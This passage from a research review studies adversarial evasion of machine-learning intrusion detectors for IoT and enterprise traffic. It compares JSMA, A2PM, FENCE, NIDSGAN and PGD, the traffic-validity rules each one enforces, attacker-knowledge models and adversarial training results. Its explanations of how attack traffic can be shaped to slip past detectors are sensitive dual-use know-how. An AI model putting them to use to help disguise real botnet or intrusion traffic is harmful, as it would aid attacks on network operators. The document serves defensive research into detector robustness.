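JSMA and OnePixel each gave the flow two incompatible connection states, and JSMA also gave it two protocols. Once OnePixel had picked a category column, it could not avoid an invalid result, because switching between one-hot categories takes two changes and OnePixel makes only one. A2PM gave the flow a combination of state and history that other DDoS flows in the dataset already had.

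One flow can illustrate how the methods fail but is too little evidence to estimate how often. The team also judged realism by comparing records, without sending any packets.

Their other example, a Slowloris flow from the non-IoT dataset CIC-IDS2017, shows a weakness in A2PM. JSMA gave this flow two destination ports, while A2PM changed several timing measures. Vitorino and colleagues describe A2PM's version as valid traffic that a network could transmit, but the published figures contradict each other. Multiplying packets per second by duration should give the same packet count as dividing duration by the mean gap between packets and adding one, since a flow has one more packet than it has gaps.

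| | Original flow | A2PM's version |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 109.0 s | 119.0 s |
| Packets per second | 0.0825 | 0.0429 |
| Mean gap between packets | 13.6 s | 19.4 s |
| Packets implied by the rate | 9.0 | 5.1 |
| Packets implied by the mean gap | 9.0 | 7.1 |

The columns of the original flow are consistent with nine packets. The altered flow would need about five packets to match one column and about seven to match another. Neither figure is a whole number, so no sequence of packets could produce the flow. The paper introduces interval patterns for unrelated numerical columns, but A2PM moved duration, rate and mean gap, which are closely related, each within its own range.

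IoT-23 offers fewer chances for this error, because the team's version has eight numerical columns, compared with 58 in the CIC-IDS2017 table. But the configuration for IoT-23 also treated numbers and categories separately. A2PM could therefore give the state S0, which normally means that the other side never answered, to a flow whose other columns record replies. The method itself allows a different configuration that links the numbers and categories to prevent this.

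The learned ranges also depend on how much traffic was recorded for each attack. The CIC-IDS2017 sample contained only 11 flows from the Heartbleed attack, too few to show how much the attack's traffic can vary.

### Generative models with constraints

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two neural networks against each other. The generator produces artificial records, and the discriminator tries to tell them from real ones, which pushes the generator towards records that look real. These records can still break the rules of real traffic, and early GANs for network traffic enforced few of those rules. In the Polymorphic attack, which the 2023 survey describes, a GAN freely changes all features except those that matter most to a cyber-attack. This may preserve the cyber-attack's purpose, but it does not keep the other features consistent.

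Zolbayar, Weisman and colleagues (2022) added explicit rules in *Generating Practical Adversarial Network Traffic Flows Using NIDSGAN*. NIDSGAN keeps certain features constant for each type of attack, allows only the flags and services that suit the protocol, and never changes one-hot columns. It then clips every other value to the range recorded for that type of attack.

They compared NIDSGAN with IDSGAN and with AdvGAN, a GAN-based attack on image classifiers, on the old dataset NSL-KDD. Without constraints, all three fooled the detector every time. With constraints, AdvGAN's success rate fell to 0%, IDSGAN's to 19% and NIDSGAN's to 96%. AdvGAN's result shows how little an image method may achieve under constraints. The gap between the methods is less informative, because only NIDSGAN was trained with the constraints used to judge all three.

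With the constraints, NIDSGAN also had to make changes about twice as large to reach 80% success. On CIC-IDS2017, it had little success disguising botnet traffic when the changes were small. Zolbayar and colleagues attribute this to the small number of botnet flows, which left narrow permitted ranges. That can't be the whole explanation, because infiltration attacks, the smallest class, were among the easiest to disguise.

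NIDSGAN has no explicit arithmetic rules. Its generator may learn from the discriminator to keep bytes, duration and rate consistent with each other, but nothing guarantees this. The next table compares the rules each method enforces and includes Grini and colleagues' filter for reference.

| Rule | Grini and colleagues' filter | FENCE | A2PM | NIDSGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One protocol per flow | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by leaving the protocol unchanged |
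| Range of numerical values | No | Yes | Yes, for each class | Yes, for each class |
| Arithmetic between columns | No | Yes, where someone has listed the link | No | No |
| Minimum no greater than maximum | No | Yes | No | No |
| Limits specific to a type of attack | No | No | Yes | Yes |

FENCE best handles the links between columns, while A2PM and NIDSGAN best handle what distinguishes one attack from another. These strengths don't conflict, so a method could combine them.

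### From altered rows to real packets

All these methods produce rows of data that someone still has to turn into packets. Zolbayar and colleagues name tools that might replay altered traffic but leave the experiment to future work.

Three papers from 2026 come closer to real IoT traffic. Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation*, claim black-box evasion of IoT detectors on the Bot-IoT and ToN-IoT datasets, but their reported results come from altered flow records, not replayed packets. Ahsan and Liu (2026), in *Uncovering and Understanding FPR Manipulation Attack in Industrial IoT Networks*, report that harmless MQTT traffic can raise false alarms in several public detectors, with success rates of 80% to 100%. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) found, on the UQ-IoT dataset,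 that altered traffic became less effective after the researchers saved it as capture files and read it back.

That loss is expected given the mapping φ from packets to rows. Success rates measured only on rows could therefore be too high, even when every row passes its checks.

### What the attacker controls

An attacker can prompt replies but can't set their size or timing, which depend on the software at the other end. For example, a hijacked camera trying passwords on a neighbouring device can get more refusals by trying more often, but it can't make a 60-byte refusal 90 bytes long.

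This restricts the totals as well. A row's total is the number of bytes the attacker sends plus the number that come back. If the replies add up to 5,000 bytes, the total cannot be 4,000, however few bytes the attacker sends. An attack that treats the total as a free variable could easily set it to 4,000.

The attacker also has to choose each packet before seeing the replies to it, so they can't plan the finished row exactly. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), a paper on industrial IoT, stresses that attackers can modify only their outgoing packets, and argues that feature-space success rates systematically overstate what attackers could achieve in practice. "Systematically" is too strong, because a small perturbation budget can also exclude large changes that a real attacker could make.

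FENCE changes only features that the attacker can control. Against the network that judges single connections, these are bytes sent, packets sent and duration. Against the network that uses totals for each port, it can change 432 of 756 features, all of which describe sent traffic. In both cases the attacker can only add traffic, to avoid removing something the attack needs. This rule is cautious, but it doesn't keep every kind of attack working. Extra bytes leave a stolen file intact, whereas stretching a rapid flood over a longer time may make it harmless.

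Chernikova and Oprea also assume that the attacker owns the destination server and that the server sends nothing back. An ordinary TCP connection can't carry data until the server has answered, so the resulting rows describe unusual traffic, although CTU-13 contains real rows like them.

Their assumption about the server shows that an attacker's control over a column depends on the type of attack as well as on the column. When malware reports to its operator, the operator controls both ends and can shape the replies, but when the same malware scans other devices or guesses their passwords, the replies come from devices the operator doesn't control. IoT botnets do both, so a single list of fixed columns will be too strict for some flows and too loose for others.

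A2PM doesn't make this distinction. Its IoT-23 configuration let every numerical column change, whichever side had produced the traffic. It also let the connection state change, though whether a connection succeeds depends partly on the other end. The recorded ranges show what attacks have looked like, but an attacker may not be able to choose every value in them.

### What the attacker knows

Most studies assume an attacker who knows far more than a real attacker would. In her 2024 thesis, Alatwi found that 57% of 112 studies gave the attacker white-box access. She and Morisset had found 60% in a smaller 2021 review.

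Apruzzese and colleagues describe such assumptions more precisely than the labels "white-box" and "black-box" do. They list five kinds of power over a detector and judge how easily an attacker could obtain each one. They assume that the attacker already controls a device inside the network, which fits IoT botnets well.

| Power | What the attacker can do | How realistic it is |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Read or change the data that trained the detector | Unlikely, and for a commercial product it would usually mean breaking into the vendor |
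| Feature set | Know which columns the detector uses | Partial knowledge is realistic, full knowledge is hard to get |
| Detection model | Know the trained model's internal settings | Very unlikely |
| Oracle | See the detector's answers to chosen inputs | Difficult, and usually limited to a few uncertain answers |
| Manipulation depth | Change packets, or only the finished rows | Changing packets is realistic, while changing rows requires control of the feature extractor |

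The most realistic attacker changes real packets and knows some of the features the detector uses, but cannot see its decisions or access its training data. Apruzzese and colleagues think someone of average skill could do this at low cost. An attacker who had taken over the detector would not need adversarial examples, because they could defeat it directly.

An attacker who wants to use a detector as an oracle has to avoid setting off alerts and find a way to see the detector's answers. Apruzzese and colleagues identify three ways the answers could leak: the network automatically blocks flagged traffic, the attacker gets into the detector's logs, or the attacker buys the same commercial product and tests it privately. They consider the last option feasible only for skilled and motivated attackers, who would also have to reproduce the target's network.

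That judgement fits a company or a factory better than a home. A household gateway with a built-in detector may be a cheap, mass-produced device that anyone can buy, with much the same settings in every house. If so, attackers could test privately against some IoT products more easily than the 2021 model suggests. None of the experiments discussed here measured this.

Their review includes three earlier attacks in which the attackers had different powers. The first attacker had partial knowledge of the features and no answers from the detector, and cut the detection rate from 99.9% to 70%. The second could query the detector and evaded it in almost 80% of cases after a few dozen queries. The third could read and add to the training data, and reduced accuracy from over 95% to nearly 50%. Attackers with more power did more damage, but the three attacks were tested on different detectors and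 datasets, so the pattern is only suggestive.

Methods that handle the rules better often still assume, by these standards, that the attacker knows a lot. FENCE assumes full access to the model, though Chernikova and Oprea also test an attacker who knows only how the detector represents its features. A2PM requires knowledge of the feature set and a label after every round of changes. Vitorino and colleagues acknowledge in their 2023 survey that this takes many queries. A2PM is therefore more useful to a defender testing a detector than for modelling how an outsider would attack.

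NIDSGAN's results show how much these assumptions can matter. Zolbayar and colleagues varied how many labelled flows the attacker could use to build a substitute model, then attacked a detector they had designed themselves.

| Labelled flows available to the attacker | Success rate on NSL-KDD | Success rate on CIC-IDS2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 19% | 90% |
| 740 | 60% | 98% |
| 10,000 | 96% | 99% |

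An attacker with few examples usually failed on NSL-KDD, but 140 flows were enough on CIC-IDS2017. The team attributes this partly to CIC-IDS2017's larger share of benign traffic and wider permitted ranges. Even the weakest attacker had an advantage, because the team drew the flows from each dataset's training set, so they came from the same network as the detector's training data. An attacker who had recorded traffic from different devices would probably build a poorer substitute.

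Nassiri et al. avoid impossible rows in another way. One of their attacks targets a type of model that takes labelled examples as input each time it makes a prediction. The attacker chooses which genuine flows serve as examples and does not alter them, so every row obeys the traffic rules. However, the attacker needs influence over the detector's reference data, which is close to the access that Apruzzese and colleagues consider hardest to get.

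### Evidence of use by criminals

All the results above come from researchers' experiments, so they can't show whether, or how often, criminals use adversarial examples against IoT detectors. Apruzzese and colleagues wrote in 2021 that real attackers were turning their attention to weaknesses in machine learning, but gave no example to support this.

The one example that Apruzzese and colleagues give of an attack on a widely used product also comes from researchers, and it targeted a phishing filter rather than a network detector. In 2016 a team studied the filter in Google's Chrome browser. Because it ran on the user's own computer, the team could test as many web pages as they liked and see every verdict. They worked out which algorithm the filter used and which features mattered most, and lowered one malicious page's score from 0.99 to 0.45. Apruzzese and colleagues attribute the weakness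 to the filter's location, and argue that a detector on a separate, guarded server would be much harder to study. Some IoT detectors run on the device itself, where a buyer might be able to experiment just as freely.

Such attacks may be happening even if there are no public cases. A successful evasion raises no alert, and an operator who discovers the intrusion later may not be able to tell an adversarial example from an ordinary detector error. Companies may also keep their incidents private. But a high evasion rate in a laboratory is not evidence that criminals have adopted the method.

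The views of companies don't settle the question either. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2020 study which found that organisations knew about adversarial attacks but did not treat them as a top priority. They take this as a sign that most research considers unfeasible attacks. But they report that the organisations didn't prioritise the attacks because they had no effective defence, which could be just as true of a serious threat.

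Criminals may also have easier options. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that a new malware variant, unlike anything in the training data, could evade a detector without any adversarial calculation.

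## Are detectors still easy to fool when impossible traffic is excluded?

Published results conflict. Two experiments tested random forests on corrected versions of the CIC-IDS2017 dataset. In one, an attack cut the share of malicious flows detected from 99.92% to 0.01%. In the other, the random forest still detected 99.7% of malicious flows under a different set of attacks. Both experiments kept the altered values within ranges recorded from traffic, but they differed in which features the attacker could change and by how much. Those choices may matter as much as the rules that exclude impossible traffic.

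### Do traffic rules protect a detector?

Rules limit an attacker to rows in the feasible set X_Ω. An unconstrained attacker can choose those rows too, so the best attack under the rules can be no stronger than the best attack without them. Researchers had to measure how much the rules weaken attacks.

Ryan Sheatsley's team tested this in 2020, in *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*. They expected network data to be harder to attack than images. They trained neural networks on NSL-KDD and on UNSW-NB15, a 2015 dataset of generated traffic, and trained others on handwritten digits and road signs for comparison. Their attack was a version of JSMA that could raise or lower each feature. It allowed a service or flag only with protocols that had appeared with it at least once in the training data. If the attack picked a service that runs only over TCP, it also switched the flow to TCP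 and zeroed the columns that don't apply to TCP.

The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time, about as often as on images. Against one of the NSL-KDD networks, it changed about four features per row and got at least 99% of the attacked rows of every type classified as "benign". The team concluded that constraints do not appear to make a domain robust.

But the detectors were poor even before the attack, with test accuracies of about 77% and 75%. In the run that the paper reports in detail, the network labelled 2,532 of 6,416 malicious rows (39%) benign before anyone altered them. The attack also repeatedly used two feature values that occur mostly in benign rows of NSL-KDD. That may be a quirk of an old dataset more than a weakness that other detectors share.

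The rules covered which categories could go together, so a row could satisfy them and still have inconsistent quantities. They also didn't guarantee that an altered attack would still work, since an attack that needs one service may fail when the row names another. The team couldn't replay such old attacks to check, so they let the attacker change only a random subset of features. They reasoned that if evasion still succeeded, protecting the columns that an attack depends on wouldn't stop it either. They made 17.7 million examples from 317 malicious rows that the network classified most confidently. The success rate fell markedly once the attacker controlled fewer than about 12 of the 41 features, and was just under 50% with five. This is a clever workaround, but a real attacker doesn't control a random subset, and five random columns may include some that only the server can set.

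A year later, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues concluded in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) that constraints "add robustness", which looks like the opposite finding. They used an algorithm from formal logic to learn which combinations of values the data allowed, and ran PGD. Up to 82% of the examples PGD produced broke the learned rules. They then used a solver to change up to a fifth of each invalid row's features to make it valid. Enforcing the rules raised a model's accuracy by up to 34%.

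That 34% comes from a dataset of phishing websites, not network traffic. The scoring also counts a row as correctly classified if the solver fails to make it valid. This is a fair way to judge PGD, but another attack might have found a valid row where PGD didn't. Sheatsley and colleagues built an attack that changes one feature at each step. After ten steps, at most 10% of its examples broke the rules, and the solver could repair almost all of those. With PGD, nearly 60% broke the rules.

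The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because rules are a serious obstacle to an attack that changes every column but a much smaller obstacle to an attack that changes few columns.

### Constrained attacks on tree-based detectors

Both of those papers attacked neural networks directly, and neither used IoT traffic. In 2023, Vitorino and colleagues tested four tree-based models on IoT-23 and Bot-IoT. Three were the commonly used random forest, XGBoost and LightGBM. The fourth, isolation forest, learns without labels by splitting the data at random and treating rows that become isolated after few splits as anomalies. They attacked the models with A2PM, which keeps its changes within the values recorded for each class of attack. A2PM could make up to 30 attempts at each malicious flow and used only the detector's predicted labels.

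With two labels, benign and malicious, all four models detected over 99% of the unaltered malicious flows in IoT-23. Under attack, XGBoost had the lowest detection rate, 68.35%. Rates fell further on Bot-IoT, to 26.04% for LightGBM and 34.31% for the isolation forest, although the isolation forest hadn't reached 85% even on unaltered flows. About 32% of malicious flows therefore evaded XGBoost on IoT-23, and about 74% evaded LightGBM on Bot-IoT.

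The team also trained versions of the three supervised models that named the type of attack. LightGBM's accuracy on IoT-23 fell to 32.11% when the adversarial method could aim for any wrong label, but only to 57.78% when it had to reach "benign". On Bot-IoT, random forest and XGBoost fell to about 65% when any wrong label was allowed, but kept 87.50% and 97.14% respectively when the target was "benign". The "benign" scores are the relevant ones for evasion, because a flood that the detector mistakes for a scan still sets off an alert.

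Adversarial training, which added one altered copy of each malicious flow to the training data, removed most of the damage. On Bot-IoT, every two-label model except the isolation forest then scored above 97% under attack. However, A2PM produced both the training copies and the test attacks. The team used a single simple change for training and a full search for testing, and fitted A2PM separately to the training and test data. Both still moved values within the recorded patterns of the same attack classes, so the recovery shows resistance to A2PM's kind of change and may not extend to changes made by other methods.

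Because these scores exclude benign flows, some of the gain could also have come with extra false alarms. The paper reports no false-alarm rates.

A later benchmark from the same research group does report them, though for enterprise traffic. Vitorino, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Robustness Benchmark for Enterprise Network Intrusion Detection*, attacked four tree ensembles with A2PM, allowing 15 rounds of changes. On a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, they detected these shares of malicious flows:

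| Model | Unaltered flows | Under attack | Under attack, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.92% | 0.01% | 99.08% |
| XGBoost | 99.94% | 0.01% | 99.64% |
| LightGBM | 99.79% | 0.03% | 86.10% |
| Explainable boosting machine | 99.84% | 0.11% | 95.02% |

The adversarially trained models raised false alarms on at most 0.19% of benign flows, so their detection rates had not recovered because they flagged everything. The recovery was much weaker on HIKARI, a 2021 dataset that includes attacks on encrypted traffic. After adversarial training, LightGBM detected 72.01% of the unaltered malicious flows in HIKARI but only 15.63% of the altered ones.

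The middle column shows that, with ordinary training, these detectors recognised almost no altered attacks, even though A2PM kept its changes within recorded values. Much of this is probably because the models received only 24 features, all describing timing or transmission rates.

### Zaro's restricted attacker

In November 2026, Zaro got almost the opposite result for tree ensembles on corrected CIC-IDS2017. He trained a random forest, XGBoost, a convolutional network and an FT-Transformer, which applies the attention mechanism used in language models to the columns of a table. He repeated each experiment five times with different samples and set each alert threshold so that about 1% of benign flows would cause false alarms.

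His attacker could change 42 of the 82 features, including the packets it sent, their sizes and timing, and some totals for the whole flow. The server's replies, the protocol and the TCP flags stayed fixed. He measured the budget on a logarithmic scale. If σ is a feature's standard deviation on that scale, a step of ε changes its value x so that

1 + |x| grows or shrinks by a factor of e^(εσ)

For a typical changeable feature, this factor is 1.9 at a budget of 0.2 and 5 at a budget of 0.5. A flow of 999 bytes could therefore grow to about 1,900 bytes under the smaller budget and 5,000 under the larger. Zaro considers the smaller change plausible for an attacker who controls packet sizes and sending rate, and includes the larger as a stress test.

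He ran FGSM, PGD, a query-based search that checks the detector's score after each change, and, for the trees, a search that tries values on either side of the model's thresholds. The table gives the lowest detection rate under any of these attacks.

| | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered flows | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Budget up to 0.2 | 99.7% | 99.7% | 90.9% | 94.6% |
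| Budget of 0.5 | 99.3% | 99.2% | 18.7% | 66.7% |

Random changes of the same size left the convolutional network at 96.7% even at a budget of 0.5, so its collapse depended on the direction of the changes, not just their size. The network's result ranged from 7.1% to 31.5% across runs.

A high score under attack may only mean that the attack was weak, as XGBoost's results under ZOO and Square Attack showed earlier, so Zaro checked with an exact search. Because a tree ensemble has a finite number of thresholds, he could write the attack as yes-or-no choices with linear constraints, and a solver could prove that no permitted change would get a flow past the detector. On samples of up to 200 flows per attack family in each run, the solver proved that at a budget of 0.2 the random forest would detect at least 99.8% of flows and XGBoost 100.0%, after rounding. At 0.5 the figures were 98.8% and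 99.3%.

This answers the question within the limits that Zaro set, but those limits exclude some realistic attacks. In an ordinary TCP connection, nearly every packet carries an acknowledgement flag, and sending more requests usually brings more replies. An attacker who doubled the number of packets would therefore also change the flag and reply columns, which the experiment holds fixed. Zaro argues that his choice of features favours the attacker, since some of the 42, such as bytes per second, depend partly on the replies. That is true of those features, but holding the reply columns fixed favours the detector.

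### When repairs make little difference

Between 74% and 93% of Zaro's altered flows broke at least one of the eight arithmetic identities between features that he checked. Even at the smallest budget, 0.05, the share was 74% to 81%. Every unaltered test flow satisfies all eight identities, so the alterations caused the violations. He then repeated the main attacks and recalculated the dependent columns after each step.

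| | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget up to 0.2, without repair | 99.8% | 99.8% | 90.9% | 94.6% |
| Budget up to 0.2, with repair | 99.8% | 99.8% | 94.3% | 93.2% |
| Query-based search at 0.5, without repair | 99.8% | 99.3% | 18.7% | 66.7% |
| Query-based search at 0.5, with repair | 99.7% | 99.4% | 20.7% | 65.6% |

The first row differs slightly from the earlier table because he did not repeat the threshold search for trees. None of the changes at a budget of 0.5 was statistically significant. At that budget, the convolutional network was still easy to fool with consistent flows, and the trees were still hard to fool.

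This contrasts with the steep fall in attack severity that Grini and colleagues saw after filtering. Their filter acted on finished examples, so the attack could not adjust. Zaro's experiment repaired rows during the search, and the attack continued from the corrected row. His attacks also never changed the protocol columns, where many of the worst faults in generic attacks occur. Rows with inconsistent arithmetic therefore make a test unsound, but they don't always make the detector look weaker than it is.

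Zaro acknowledges that a flow can satisfy all eight identities even if no packets could produce it. Attacks can lose much more of their effect when the altered traffic has to be converted to packets. In *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, the altered traffic got nearly the same malicious scores as the original after the round trip through packet files described earlier.

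### Tabular foundation models on botnet traffic

In November 2026, Nassiri et al. compared two tabular foundation models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, with XGBoost on N-BaIoT and CIC-IDS2017, giving each model 2,000 labelled rows. Tabular foundation models are a newer kind of detector that learns in advance from many tables, then takes labelled examples as input and needs no further training.

The evasion test ran a form of projected gradient descent (PGD) against a small neural network trained to imitate each model's output probabilities, then tried the altered inputs on the real model. It also tried random noise with the same maximum size. Subtracting the noise's success rate from the attack's measures the gain from choosing the direction of the changes.

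| Model | Largest gain over noise, N-BaIoT | Largest gain over noise, CIC-IDS2017 |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-2.5 | 54.3 points, at a budget of 0.3 | 38.0 points, at 0.2 |
| TabICL | 51.4 points, at 0.5 | 35.1 points, at 0.05 |
| XGBoost | 52.0 points, at 0.1 | 38.5 points, at 0.3 |

An attack's success rate can be misleading on its own, because noise also overturns some correct predictions. At a budget of 0.5 on N-BaIoT, the attack overturned 64.7% of XGBoost's correct predictions, but noise overturned 26.1%. On CIC-IDS2017, the gap between attack and noise for TabICL shrank from 35.1 percentage points at the smallest budget to 0.6 at the largest, where almost any disturbance of that size would have worked as well as the attack.

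The paper's "evasion rate" is also broader than the usual one. It counts any correct prediction that changes, so it doesn't separate missed attacks from new false alarms.

Nassiri et al.'s attack could change every feature and followed no traffic rules, so they claim only to have found weaknesses in the models. They add that the largest perturbation budgets may be unrealistic for some features. Their experiment shows that the new models can be evaded, but not how well they would detect valid botnet traffic.

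### Why do the results for trees disagree?

The studies differ in several ways at once. The table also includes the 2026 experiment by Raj and colleagues, who used ACI-IoT-2023, a dataset of 1.2 million IoT flows.

| Study | Data | What the attack could change | Limit on the change | Result for tree ensembles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitorino and colleagues, 2023 | IoT-23 and Bot-IoT | Quantities, and categories in recorded combinations | Values recorded for the attack class | Detection as low as 68.35% and 26.04% |
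| Vitorino and colleagues, 2024 | Corrected CIC-IDS2017 | Timing and rates, the detector's only inputs | Values recorded for the attack class | Detection as low as 0.01% |
| Zaro, 2026 | Corrected CIC-IDS2017 | 42 of 82 features | A factor of about 1.9 for a typical feature | Detection of at least 99.7% |
| Nassiri et al., 2026 | N-BaIoT and CIC-IDS2017 | Every feature | 0.05 to 0.5 standard deviations | Attack beat noise by up to 52.0 and 38.5 points |
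| Raj and colleagues, 2026 | ACI-IoT-2023 | Features in general, with no traffic rules | 0.01 to 0.1 standard deviations | Accuracy of about 27% at the smallest budget |

None of these studies changed one factor at a time to find the cause, so what follows are candidate explanations.

The most convincing explanation is the choice of features. Of the 24 columns in the 2024 benchmark, 18 are among the 42 that Zaro's attacker could change, and the other six describe the server's packets. A detector that uses only those 24 columns has little other information to rely on when an attacker changes the timing. Zaro's detectors had 40 columns that the attack never changed. He suggests that his trees may rely heavily on the reply and flag columns, but he did not test this.

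The screening by Nassiri et al. gives the idea some indirect support. They removed seven columns from CIC-IDS2017 before training, each of which could separate benign from malicious flows almost on its own. Four of the seven describe the size of the server's replies, which Zaro's attacker could not alter. Nassiri et al. let the attack change all the remaining columns, and their XGBoost was much easier to fool. Retraining Zaro's trees without the fixed columns would test the idea directly.

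The size of the permitted change also matters, and the same budget allows different changes depending on how features are scaled. Nassiri et al. scaled features by their standard deviation, which a few huge transfers can inflate so much that a budget of 0.1 exceeds the whole size of a small flow. On Zaro's logarithmic scale, the same budget changes a typical feature by a factor of about 1.4. A2PM has no such budget, and the range recorded for an attack class can be very wide. But the size of the change is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Zaro's trees barely weakened when the typical factor rose to 5.

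Zaro's alert threshold may also have helped. He accepted false alarms on about 1% of benign flows, while the random forest in the 2024 benchmark raised them on 0.11%. A detector that tolerates more false alarms can flag flows with lower scores, so an attack has to lower its score further to avoid detection.

The random forest that Raj and colleagues tested may have collapsed for a different reason. At the budget of 0.01 that broke it, a convolutional network kept 95.5% accuracy, the reverse of Zaro's ranking. Their features included the flow's identifier, converted to a number, and its timestamp, both of which Zaro removed before training. Researchers usually stage each attack at a set time, so a forest can learn when an attack took place instead of what it looks like. If the timestamps have a standard deviation of one day, a step of 0.01 moves a flow by about 14 minutes, perhaps out of the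 period when the attack ran. Raj and colleagues also measured accuracy across twelve classes of traffic, so mistaking one attack for another counted as an error.

Duplicate flows are a weaker explanation. Zaro removed 384,774 flows, nearly all of them exact copies, while Vitorino and colleagues don't mention removing duplicates in either paper. A model that has memorised repeated rows might fail when those rows change slightly. But Nassiri et al. also removed duplicates, and their attack still worked on XGBoost.

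Class balance doesn't explain the results well either. A2PM did more damage on Bot-IoT, where benign flows are extremely rare, than on IoT-23, where they make up nearly half the sample. Alatwi had proposed the opposite, that a shortage of benign traffic in Bot-IoT made evasion harder. Benign flows were the majority in both experiments on corrected CIC-IDS2017, yet trees failed in one and held up in the other.

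The difference between IoT and enterprise traffic can't explain the split either. The lowest and highest detection rates in the table both come from the same enterprise dataset, and XGBoost did badly on both kinds of traffic in the experiment by Nassiri et al. IoT traffic may still affect how easily an attacker can hide. Testing this would require running the same attack against detectors for both kinds of network, with the attacker allowed to change the same features in each.

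### Attacks missing from the training data

All the tests so far alter attacks that the detector was trained on. Zaro also retrained each detector without one entire family of attacks, then tested it on that family's unaltered flows. Those flows are recorded traffic, so a network can certainly produce them.

| Family missing from training | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | FT-Transformer |
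|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Distributed denial of service | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Port scans | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Password guessing | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Average over all six families | 76.2% | 40.2% | 25.8% | 22.8% |

The average includes botnet traffic and web attacks, which had only 221 and 32 test flows per run. Every model detected distributed denial of service, probably because ordinary denial of service was still in the training data and produces similar traffic. The training data had no attacks that closely resembled port scans or password guessing, and most detectors missed nearly all of them.

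The results depended heavily on chance. The random forest detected between 80.8% and 85.1% of the unfamiliar port scans in two runs and between 22.9% and 25.9% in the other three, although the runs differed only in the random sampling and the model's starting point.

Detectors that learn only from benign traffic missed most new attacks, even though they don't rely on examples of past ones. At the same false-alarm rate, an isolation forest detected an average of 10.5%, and an autoencoder, a neural network that flags traffic it can't reconstruct well, detected 4.6%. Benign traffic includes many odd flows, and an attack has to look stranger than nearly all of them to stand out.

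The gap also appeared on a second enterprise dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, though it was smaller for the trees. XGBoost detected at least 99.1% of altered flows at budgets up to 0.2 and 71.0% of flows from missing families. The convolutional network's figures were 96.3% and 28.5%.

These results fit the suggestion by Apruzzese and colleagues that a criminal could get past a detector by using new malware, without any adversarial calculation. On Zaro's data, XGBoost caught almost every disguised version of a password-guessing attack it had been trained on. When password guessing was missing from its training data, it caught only about one in 24 undisguised password-guessing flows.

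## Does training on unrealistic examples protect against realistic ones?

Adversarial training restored most of the performance that the tree-based detectors tested by Vitorino and colleagues had lost under A2PM attacks. The training examples also came from A2PM, which keeps its changes within recorded values. Other researchers train on the output of FGSM or PGD, much of which describes traffic that no network could carry. Training on such examples might harden a detector against real attacks with little downside, or it might only improve detection of traffic the detector will never receive.

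### The case against impossible examples

In 2023 Vitorino and colleagues argued that unrealistic examples teach a model characteristics that real traffic never shows. They expect that the model won't learn the subtle differences a real attacker would exploit, and that it may get worse at classifying ordinary traffic. They describe the second harm as accidental data poisoning and warn that it could create hidden backdoors, which are patterns that reliably trigger a wrong answer. In their 2022 paper on A2PM, they made the stronger claim that training on unrealistic cyber-attacks "only deteriorates" how well a model generalises to real networks.

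If every altered flow in the training data has fractions in its protocol columns, as FGSM's flows do, the model can learn to flag altered flows by the fractions alone. It will then do well against more FGSM examples, but what it learned won't help it detect a real attacker's flow, which has whole numbers in those columns.

The 2023 paper supports the claim with citations but does not test it. The team compared ordinary training with training on A2PM's examples, but did not train any models on impossible examples. Their results show that constrained examples can help, but not that unconstrained ones would have helped less or done harm.

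### The case for cheap examples

The opposing argument starts with the time it takes to make examples, because a defender needs thousands to train on, while an attacker may need only a few that succeed. In 2022 Dyrmishi and colleagues measured how long different attacks took to make one example.

| Task | Generic attack | Realistic attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet detection | PGD, 0.12 s | FENCE, 0.95 s | 8 |
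| Text classification | DeepWordBug, 0.15 s | TextFooler, 0.70 s | 5 |
| Windows malware detection | PGD, 0.002 s | AIMED, 45.3 s | 22,650 |

At these speeds, generating a thousand malware examples takes two seconds with PGD and more than twelve hours with AIMED. Realistic attacks also take more work to set up. Standard software libraries include PGD, but a constrained attack usually needs an expert to write the rules, and an attack that edits malware has to run on an isolated machine.

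There is a mathematical argument too. In the notation used earlier, S is the set of changes that adversarial training covers, L is the loss and X_Ω is the set of rows that obey the traffic rules. For any model,

max L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ in S with x + δ in X_Ω ≤ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S

A model that withstands every change in S also withstands the valid changes in S. But PGD finds only some of the harmful changes in S, so training on its examples doesn't guarantee a low loss on the rest. Real attackers may also make valid changes that are too large to fall within S.

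### PGD training against a constrained botnet attack

Dyrmishi and colleagues tested the idea on three botnets from CTU-13, the dataset used to develop FENCE. For each botnet, they trained one neural network in the ordinary way, one on PGD examples and one on FENCE examples. They attacked all three networks with FENCE, trying to get botnet traffic labelled benign. The training attacks took five steps per example, within an L2 distance of 12, and the test attack took 100 steps.

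Before training, they checked the examples against written rules for the dataset. Every FENCE example obeyed the rules and no PGD example did. The table also gives each detector's ROC AUC on unaltered traffic. This is the chance that the detector scores a random botnet row as more suspicious than a random normal row. Guessing would give 50%.

| Botnet | Training | ROC AUC, unaltered traffic | Accuracy under FENCE |
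|---|---|---|---|
| Neris | Ordinary | 97.54% | 0% |
| Neris | PGD | 97.30% | 100% |
| Neris | FENCE | 96.61% | 100% |
| Rbot | Ordinary | 63.52% | 84.85% |
| Rbot | PGD | 63.52% | 100% |
| Rbot | FENCE | 59.64% | 100% |
| Virut | Ordinary | 79.96% | 70.84% |
| Virut | PGD | 78.75% | 100% |
| Virut | FENCE | 71.91% | 100% |

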